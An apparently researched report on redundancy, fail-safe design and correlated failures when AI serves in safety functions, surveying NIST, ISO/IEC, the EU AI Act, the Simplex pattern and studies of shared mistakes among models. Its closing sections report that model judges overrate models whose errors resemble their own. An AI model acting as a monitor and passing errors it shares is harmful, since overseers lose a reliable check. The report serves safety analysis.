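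According to the note, the profile will address the sector's "stringent requirements", including deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of stopping all at once) and fail-safe operation. Redundancy is not on this list, and the note mentions it only in the example of robots and vehicles.

The profile also has to resolve a conflict in the list between fail-safe operation, which often means stopping, and graceful degradation, which means continuing with reduced performance. A water plant can close its valve for a few hours, but a hospital's electricity supply can't be interrupted for that long. Where stopping is dangerous, the operator needs a second way to keep the service going, so a fail-safe design can't replace redundancy.

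According to NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, the profile will guide operators towards practices "to consider" and help them communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. The profile will remain guidance, but helping operators communicate requirements could have more effect than the advice itself, because an operator can turn a suggestion into a contract term. For example, a water company could require its supplier to show that no single sensor failure leaves a valve open.

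NIST planned to gather comments through a mailing list and an online community before developing the profile. It appears not to have released a draft by early December 2026.

NIST is also revising the main framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice in the document, the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes don't concern redundancy, but they could affect GOVERN 3.1, which deals with the diversity of teams. NIST intends to update the Playbook after the framework, so the Playbook's sentence on backups could still change.

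### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001 does use "shall", but its requirements mostly concern how a company manages its AI. NIST has published a table that matches the outcomes in its own framework to the final draft of the standard. For the outcomes that bear on failure and backup, the matches are:

| NIST outcome | Matching topics in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| MANAGE 2.4: switching off a system | Design and development processes, technical documentation, information for users, intended use |
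| MEASURE 2.6: safety and failing safely | Risk assessment, verification and validation, operation and monitoring, event logs |
| MANAGE 2.3: responding to unknown risks | Risk assessment, risk treatment, corrective action |
| MANAGE 2.1: resources and non-AI alternatives | Resources and their documentation |

None of the clause titles in NIST's table contains the word "redundancy", "backup" or "failure". The closest equivalents to an off switch are processes and documents. It is useful for a company to describe its shutdown procedure in the technical documentation and tell users about it, but neither step provides a second way to shut the system down. The table shows only that two items overlap in subject, so a company that follows one has not necessarily satisfied the other.

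The standard's guidance on technical documentation does include a plan for managing failures, which can cover rolling the AI system back to an earlier version or turning off some of its features. An earlier version is a partial backup, useful when an update has introduced a fault. But the two versions probably use the same sensors and much of the same training data, so the earlier one is likely to have many of the same weaknesses.

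The risk treatment requirement is the most likely to lead to redundancy. The company has to assess its AI risks, choose how to treat them and determine which controls it needs. It then compares these controls with a list in an annex and writes a statement of applicability, which gives its reasons for including or leaving out each control. The water-monitoring firm can add a second channel if it concludes that the risk of missing a contamination is too great, or keep the single channel if it concludes that the risk is acceptable under its own criteria.

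ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk management, to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and its treatment options include changing the likelihood or the consequences of an event. A second detector would make it less likely that contaminated water reaches the town, while a smaller supply zone would limit how many people drink it. ISO/IEC 23894 leaves the organisation to choose between these options or accept the risk.

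The definition also affects which failures an organisation worries about. A water company whose main objective is uninterrupted supply might require two detectors to agree before the valve closes, so that a false alarm from one doesn't cut off the water. A company that puts its customers' health first would let either detector close it.

### What a certificate does and does not show

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found that a company's management system met the standard's requirements. The auditor expects to see a risk assessment, a risk treatment plan, assigned responsibilities and evidence that people follow the procedures. The company defines the scope of the system, so a certificate may cover only some of its products or departments.

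The certificate does not show how many sensors a product has, whether two channels share a power supply or what happens when the model is wrong. A firm can obtain one for a single-channel product if it has assessed the risk and recorded its reasons for accepting it. A firm could also fail the audit because of poor records, even if its product has an excellent redundant design.

A buyer who wants to know about single points of failure therefore needs other evidence. The statement of applicability and the treatment plan would show whether the firm considered the problem. To check whether the firm solved it, the buyer would need a system diagram and the results of tests in which engineers disabled each component. The standard does not require the firm to share any of this evidence with customers, so the buyer would have to ask for it in the contract.

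### The AI Act on acceptable risk

The AI Act's risk management and robustness requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include those used as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A detector that protects the public from contaminated water would therefore probably count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must ensure that it complies.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

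The article sets an order for choosing measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible. For risks it can't eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This resembles the order in safety engineering, where inherently safe design comes before added protection. For example, a warning in the manual that the water detector sometimes misses contamination would not excuse the provider from making a feasible design improvement.

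A second channel is usually technically feasible, so the clause gives a regulator some basis for asking why a product has only one. But Article 9 does not mention redundancy, and it has no table like those in IEC 61508 that link the severity of a hazard to a number of channels. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defines in advance. These could work like the failure targets for a safety integrity level, except that the provider sets them itself and they must suit the system's intended purpose.

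The phrase "is judged to be acceptable" does not specify who judges, but in practice the provider does so first. For AI in critical infrastructure, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The provider must describe the system's architecture in its technical documentation, so an authority that later investigates can find a single channel there, though the system may have been in use for years by then.

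### Article 15: "shall" for resilience, "may" for redundancy

Article 15(4) of the AI Act addresses redundancy directly. High-risk AI systems "shall be as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Robustness, however, "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", such as backup or fail-safe plans.

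Providers must therefore make their systems resilient, but they don't have to use redundancy to do so. A provider could instead test the model under a wider range of conditions, reject readings outside a plausible range, or choose a simpler system with fewer parts that can fail. The same article sets firmer requirements for some other problems. Systems that continue to learn after sale "shall" be developed to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into their future inputs, and protection against cyberattacks "shall" include measures against manipulated training data where appropriate.

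Article 15(4) also lets fail-safe plans count as redundancy, although engineers separate the two ideas and a fail-safe plan is not necessarily redundant. A spring that closes the water valve whenever the signal stops could count as a "technical redundancy solution" under this wording, even though nothing would close the valve if the model wrongly reported clean water.

*Recital 75* describes fail-safe plans in more detail, as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. For the water detector, such a boundary could be a combination of readings that never appeared in the training data. The system would then close the valve instead of relying on its prediction. This covers some failures in which nothing has broken, but only if the system detects that it is outside its boundaries. The recital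 presents these mechanisms as optional examples, using the words "may" and "for instance", and recitals explain a law without creating duties of their own.

It is less clear how much "as resilient as possible" demands. The more plausible reading is that the provider can choose its means but must be able to defend the result. A provider that left out a cheap and obvious second sensor would find that hard to defend, especially given Article 9's duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. A literal reading would go further and require a second channel whenever one was possible and useful, and then perhaps a third. But Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate level" of robustness, and an endless duty to add channels would make the "may" in the sentence following "as resilient as possible" pointless.

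The European Commission's *Article 15*, a web page with the legal text and a short explanation, may give a weaker impression of the duty to readers who look only at its summary. The summary describes the duty as "should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults" and does not mention redundancy. In a standard, "should" would make this a recommendation. The Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

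### Undefined terms

Article 15's terms make it harder to know what counts as enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that "robustness" is a new term in EU law and that the Act doesn't define it. They read it as protection against unintentional causes of failure, and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate attacks. But the EU's Cybersecurity Act already defines cybersecurity as covering both. The AI Act adds to the confusion by letting certificates under that law count towards its own cybersecurity requirement.

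The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity matters because the Act mentions redundancy only in connection with robustness. Two water sensors from different manufacturers may wear out nearly independently, but if both send their readings over one poorly protected network, an attacker can falsify both at once. A provider that assessed robustness and cybersecurity separately might count the sensors as two channels in the robustness assessment and fail to notice in the cybersecurity assessment that a single intrusion can compromise both.

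The Act regulates whole AI systems, while Nolte and colleagues note that machine-learning research mostly studies models. Redundancy is a property of the system. A researcher can measure how often the water company's model misjudges noisy readings, but can't tell from that score whether a second device can close the valve. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and benchmarks that test only models would not assess redundancy.

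The Act also requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle" but defines neither word. If one of two channels at the water plant fails undetected, the valve still works and performance looks consistent. Article 15 does not limit such latent failures, although the American rule for airliners restricts them.

### European standards and dates

Harmonised standards could settle some of these questions. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the Act by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The draft prEN 18228 covers risk management, and the second part of the draft prEN 18229 covers accuracy and robustness. Drafts give no presumption of conformity, so providers and regulators can't yet rely on either text to settle whether one channel is enough.

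The requirements do not apply yet either. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU product-safety laws.

### The wording compared

| Document | Text on redundancy or failure | Verb | Mentions single points of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
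| NIST framework, MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system | "are in place" | No |
| NIST framework, MEASURE 2.6 | The system can fail safely | "is demonstrated" | No |
| NIST Playbook, MANAGE 2.4 | Shutdown protocols with redundant or backup systems | "can" | No |
| NIST concept note (2026) | Redundant safety systems, as an example | "can" | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk treatment, operation and monitoring | "shall", for the management process | Not in its clause titles |
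| AI Act, Article 9 | Acceptable residual risk | "shall" | No |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Resilience to errors and faults | "shall" | No |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans | "may" | No |
| AI Act, Recital 75 | Mechanisms for safely interrupting operation | "may" | No |

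## What changes when AI is part of a safety function?

The rules for conventional safety systems assume that engineers can write down what a component should do, estimate how often it will break and detect most of its failures. None of this works well for a trained model, which can give a wrong answer while all its parts are working. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), therefore classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how far existing methods apply to it. It also describes designs that can keep a wrong answer from causing harm, but as a technical report it can't require them.

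### Wrong answers from working parts

If the palletising robot's network overlooks a crouching worker, it will do so again whenever the camera delivers the same picture. This is a systematic failure, like a programming mistake, so a new camera or computer would not help. A programmer can find and correct a mistake in ordinary code, but a neural network's behaviour comes from numerical parameters set in training. These are often too complex for people to understand or verify, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an Indian edition with the same text as TR 5469. The robot's maker can retrain the network with more pictures of crouching people, but that may also change its answers to other pictures, so the maker has to test everything again.

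The network also has no complete specification. An engineer can specify that a laser scanner must stop the arm at any reading below two metres, and a tester can check this. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which pictures show a person. The network learns from examples instead, and it is likely to get important cases wrong if the examples leave them out. Adding more examples doesn't always help, because many examples of common situations can bias the network against rare but real ones. Without a full specification, it is also hard to say when testing is complete.

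Finally, a model can fail without any signal. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Once the detector had classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it had to keep detecting it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 runs made difficult by rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the detector broke this rule 31 times and never reported a problem. Not all of these failures were complete misses, since in one the confidence dropped for only three frames.

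Yang and Wang also ran a separate monitor programmed with the rule, and it caught 29 of the 31 failures. In the other two, the detector had labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, which the rule didn't cover. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, although with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. So a monitor can detect many otherwise silent failures, but only the kinds its designers thought to describe.

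Older standards mostly discourage AI or ignore it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that the software tables in IEC 61508 do not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. The entry in the 2010 edition is narrower than the paper suggests, because it covers only AI that corrects faults. But the reasons the paper gives, such as the need for predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify, also apply to a person detector.

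### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 covers three relations between AI and safety functions. AI can perform the safety function, as in the robot. A conventional safety function can protect people from a machine that AI controls, for example when a light curtain stops an arm steered by a neural network. Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function.

The classification starts with the usage level. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels to different versions of the robot:

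| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A network detects people and stops the arm |
| A2 | In the safety system, can't make decisions automatically | A network tells a technician that the lens is getting dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the scanner's stopping logic |
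| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that displays scanner faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the arm when people approach, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it can't affect it | A network on an isolated computer counts castings |

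The second part is the technology class. AI is in Class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards are not enough but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that close the gap, and in Class III if they can't. One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III. A simple formula with hand-chosen parameters can be in Class I even if its maker calls it AI.

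The level and class together determine which methods apply:

| Level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing methods | Existing methods plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing methods | Existing methods | Existing methods |

At levels A1 to C, the model must finish learning before it goes into use, because earlier tests are weak evidence of how a model will behave after it changes. Only level D allows it to keep learning in service.

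ISO/IEC present the scheme as an example. It does not account for how severe the harm could be, so a developer can't use it to decide which SIL to aim for or how many channels to build. A network that could crush someone's finger and one that could release toxic gas can both be A1 and Class II.

### Classifying the robot's vision system

The robot's network is at level A1 because it decides by itself whether to stop the arm. Its class is harder to determine. To place the network in Class II, its maker would work through three stages: collecting the data, training the model and producing outputs. At each stage, the maker would choose desirable properties, then methods for achieving them, then criteria for accepting the result.

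One criterion for the data might be a minimum number of pictures of people who are crouching or partly hidden. A criterion for training might be a maximum miss rate on pictures the network has never seen, and one for outputs might be that the arm stops whenever a picture is too unlike the training data. The network is in Class II if the maker can show that meeting these criteria reduces the risk enough. Otherwise it is in Class III, and TR 5469 offers no way to justify using it as the safety function.

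The class therefore depends partly on how good an argument the maker can produce, and two companies could classify the same network differently.

A laser scanner can change the usage level only if the safety calculation doesn't rely on the camera to reduce risk. If the scanner alone reduces the risk enough, the camera is an extra and its network can move to level C. If the factory needs both devices to meet its safety target, a camera failure still matters and the network stays at A1. The wiring could be identical in both cases.

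A recent application shows how uncertain the boundary between levels can be. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is refuelling. Operators can use the forecast to act early, and a separate conventional system shuts down refuelling when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The paper places the AI at level D because it is not part of the shutdown function.

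But the forecasts are meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, so the AI would change how often the shutdown system has to act. TR 5469 gives that as an example of level C, which would require additional methods for a Class II model and rule out learning in service. A fault in the AI can't disable the shutdown, but the forecast and the shutdown use the same sensor inputs in this design, so faulty sensors could cause errors in both.

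### A backup, a supervisor or a vote

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, describes three designs for making AI safer. The published TR 5469 covers the same three, and Flehmig and colleagues note that developers can combine them.

The first is a backup without AI. It can be a simpler controller that performs worse but is safe, or it can just stop the machine. Something has to detect that the AI is unreliable and switch to the backup, so this design doesn't protect against silent failures, and neither does the water company's standby alarm. A scanner running in parallel with the robot's network does protect against them.

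The second is a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. If a network steers the arm, the supervisor could block any command to move faster than 250 millimetres per second or to leave a fenced area. This works well for a controller because the supervisor can often identify a dangerous command from the command alone. It works less well for a detector because the supervisor can't identify a wrong "nobody there" result without its own information about where people are.

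A person can also act as supervisor, but this may add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, wonders why the automated car is going so slowly and takes over.

The third design uses several models and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. Egawa and Mariani present this as the option when no safe limits or non-AI backup are known. They recommend also adding diversity, for example by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors or types of AI. Voting helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

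This order makes sense where a conventional backup exists, because engineers can analyse a scanner or a speed limit with established methods. A second neural network has the same specification and testing problems as the first.

### The Simplex pattern

The Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, combines a monitor with a non-AI backup. A complex controller runs the system while it stays well within safe limits. When the system approaches those limits, a decision module switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. The complex controller can be opaque because the safety argument depends on the decision module and the simple controller.

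*GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, cites uses of the pattern in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. The pattern is attractive for AI because testing and verification before deployment can't cover every situation a system will meet. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats it as a complement to testing and verification, which supply the monitor's rules and thresholds.

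Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, compared two versions for self-driving cars. In Perception Simplex, an ordinary geometric algorithm looks for obstacles in data from a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This safety layer is guaranteed to detect low obstacles only at short range, so the guarantee holds only up to a certain speed. If the network misses an obstacle that the layer detects, the car brakes to a stop.

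However, the safety layer has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex gives it the network's lane information. Safety standards usually prohibit this because an unverified output could corrupt the verified layer, so Bansal and colleagues worked out when it would be acceptable.

Their comparison uses three probabilities. A fault in lane detection leads directly to unsafe driving with probability f₁. A fault in obstacle detection does so with probability f₂ if nothing intervenes. A fault in lane detection misleads the safety layer with probability f₃. The percentages below assume, for illustration, that these are 20%, 50% and 10%:

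| What is faulty | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | f₂ = 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane detection | f₁ = 20% | f₁ = 20% | f₁ = 20% |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ = 60% | f₁ = 20% | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ = 24% |

When both functions are faulty, Perception Simplex is never riskier than Synergistic Simplex, which is never riskier than the network alone, whatever the values of the three probabilities. Sharing lane information therefore reduces safety somewhat, but only when both functions fail.

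The result depends on the assumptions that obstacles stand still or move away, all sensors work, the brakes respond, and the geometric algorithm makes no mistakes within its limits. Lane detection must also be independent of obstacle detection, which in the proof means that neither function feeds into the other. Bansal and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail if the safety layer uses information that also feeds into obstacle detection.

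This definition of independence still allows both functions to depend on a common source. In the experiments, one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare could make both wrong at once. The formulas give the risk after both functions have failed but not how often both fail, and a common cause could make that much more frequent.

The experiments were also small, with ten simulated runs per configuration. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run with the network alone and stopped in every run with either Simplex version. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex completed only 10% of the routes, compared with 70% for Synergistic Simplex. Fewer needless stops also make people less tempted to bypass the safety layer.

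### Road vehicles

Car makers have a more specific document, the publicly available specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Unlike TR 5469, it has requirements and a clause on conformity, so a company can claim to follow it.

It adds to two existing standards, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and development mistakes. ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing is broken, such as a camera system that performs poorly in low sun. Engineers use these standards to decide what the car as a whole must do, then assign part of that task to the AI system.

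Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer turns this into detailed AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points, including the range of inputs the system will face, safety analyses and weaknesses discovered in operation. Other clauses cover data, testing, monitoring on the road and re-approval of a model after retraining. The developer must also produce an assurance argument, which is a structured, evidence-based case that the AI system is safe enough.

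One clause covers choosing an architecture, but it presents specific measures as examples, and the main clause titles don't mention redundancy. The document appears to leave the number of channels to the developer's safety analysis and to ISO 26262.

Yang and Wang suggest pairing a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a simple monitor that meets ASIL B, using ISO 26262's rule on splitting a requirement. But that rule would still require the network to reach ASIL B by itself, and the network and monitor to be independent. A monitor that checks the network's output is not independent if it relies on the network to detect a pedestrian first.

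ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list from the three organizations, includes proposals from February 2026 for a version in several parts, with definitions in the first and general requirements in the second.

### The successor to TR 5469

ISO/IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), that would go further than TR 5469 because it can contain requirements. It began as a single document and now has three parts. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples.

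The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. A committee draft is an early version on which national standards bodies comment and vote. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and wrote that no standard existed on the subject.

The public can read the scope but not the requirements. The scope keeps the three relations from TR 5469, adds the use of AI to verify safety functions, and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety. According to ISO/IEC, experts on AI and on functional safety are writing the series together. The public information doesn't show whether Part 1 will require a non-AI backup, limit AI to certain SILs, or leave both decisions to developers.

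### How a single channel raises the bar

Redundancy also affects how well the AI has to perform. Pai calculated the required performance for an emergency braking system on a taxiing aircraft. The system has a single channel, in which a camera films the area ahead and a neural network detects "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn the pilots. The calculation covers this warning, not the automatic braking.

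The safety assessment allows the network and the software that processes its output to miss at most 1 sign in 5,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is a fairly lenient target because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If p is the chance of failure on one image and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

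P(miss) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The target is met as long as p is at most about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 0.1, which gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Pai notes that a single channel leads to stricter targets than a redundant design but does not calculate an alternative. Suppose the aircraft had a second system that used the airport map and its own position, and that this system missed 1 sign in 100. The same formula then gives these limits for the network:

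| Design | Signs the network channel may miss | Images the network may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1 in 5,000 | 12.4% |
| Second channel, independent failures | 1 in 50 | 26.5% |
| Second channel, which also fails in 10% of the network channel's misses from a shared cause | About 1 in 550 | 17.6% |

An independent second channel allows the first to miss 100 times as many signs, but failures with a shared cause remove most of that benefit, as they did for the two channels in the chemical plant.

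The 12 images are also a form of redundancy, and they have the same weakness. If the sign is dirty or the sun is low, the network may fail on all of them. If it always failed on all 12 together, they would be no better than one image, and the network would be allowed to miss only 0.02% of images instead of 10%, a requirement 500 times stricter. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and says engineers must therefore test the finished system on realistic sequences instead of relying on the formula.

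Testing also takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent samples to be reasonably sure that the network's true error rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the measured rate. Halving that margin would quadruple the number of samples. A second channel that allows a larger margin could therefore make the network easier to test as well as easier to build, provided engineers can show how often the two channels fail together.

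## Does a second model or supplier remove the single point of failure?

A second AI model removes the single point of failure only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Language models share mistakes far more often than they would by chance, even when different companies built them. A second model usually still reduces the risk, but by much less than the standard calculation suggests. Two suppliers can also fail together if both depend on the same cloud service or underlying model.

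The argument for redundancy has three premises:

1. Both parts perform the same function.
2. Each part rarely fails.
3. The parts fail independently, so a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely.

If all three premises are true, the chance that both models fail is the product of their individual failure rates. A developer can check the first two premises by testing each model separately, but can check the third only by testing both models on the same cases.

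### How correlation changes the result

If two parts fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the result for independent parts, and the second adds the effect of shared failures. The second term is zero when ρ is 0, and the parts always fail together when ρ is 1.

Suppose two networks watch the palletising robot's work area, either can stop the arm, and each misses 1% of the people who come too close. If their misses are independent, both networks miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, that adds 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.297 percentage points, and the total rises to about 0.31%.

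| Correlation | Both miss | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 3.3 times |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 1% | None |

If the two networks' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second network misses 31% of the people the first one misses, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. The correlation is therefore much like the beta factor used for hardware.

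Improving the individual models doesn't solve the problem, and it makes the independence assumption more misleading. If each network missed only 0.1% of people, both would miss one person in a million with independent errors, but about 300 in a million at a correlation of 0.3. Adding the second network would therefore cut misses by a factor of only 3.3.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Doubts about the third premise predate modern AI. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. By 1986, Airbus was already using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. That year, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reported a test of whether such versions fail independently.

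Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

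Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed on two of the tests.

Programmers who worked separately still made some of the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently get them wrong in the same way.

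The correlation between two programs' failures can also make a useless backup look helpful. A Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed on all of them, so it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. Yet the correlation between their failures is only 0.59, because the California program also failed on 613 other tests. When two channels have different failure rates, the share of one channel's failures that the other catches is more informative than the correlation.

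Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this experimentally. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that used a method close to the one their critics recommended and still rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

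### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once. In 121 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs combined programs from different agents. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle containing them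 when the points form a long, thin triangle.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time on average, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, this share fell below 30%. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

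### Shared mistakes in language models

The two coding studies concern programs that models wrote. Others measure the mistakes of the models themselves, which is closer to the situation when a model is a channel in a safety function. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

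| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when their makers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

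These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. When networks can only report "person" or "nobody", two misses are always the same wrong answer. The percentages matter most for designs that compare answers, because disagreement reveals that at least one model is wrong, while agreement on a wrong answer hides the mistake.

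One common design uses a second model to check the first model's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a larger model from Meta. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Meta model 51%.

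A model that judges another model's output can't catch a mistake it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared errors as correct. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, but did not establish why.

The models in both studies are now well behind the best, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

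### Is a different company different enough?

A buyer who wants diversity will probably look for a second model from another company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build, defend and test software, says that different vendor labels are weak evidence that models are independent. Vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and check their products against the same test suites. The models may also all work from one specification, with no way to flag errors in it. If the robot's makers asked two suppliers for networks that detect "standing adults", both networks might miss a crouching worker for the same reason.

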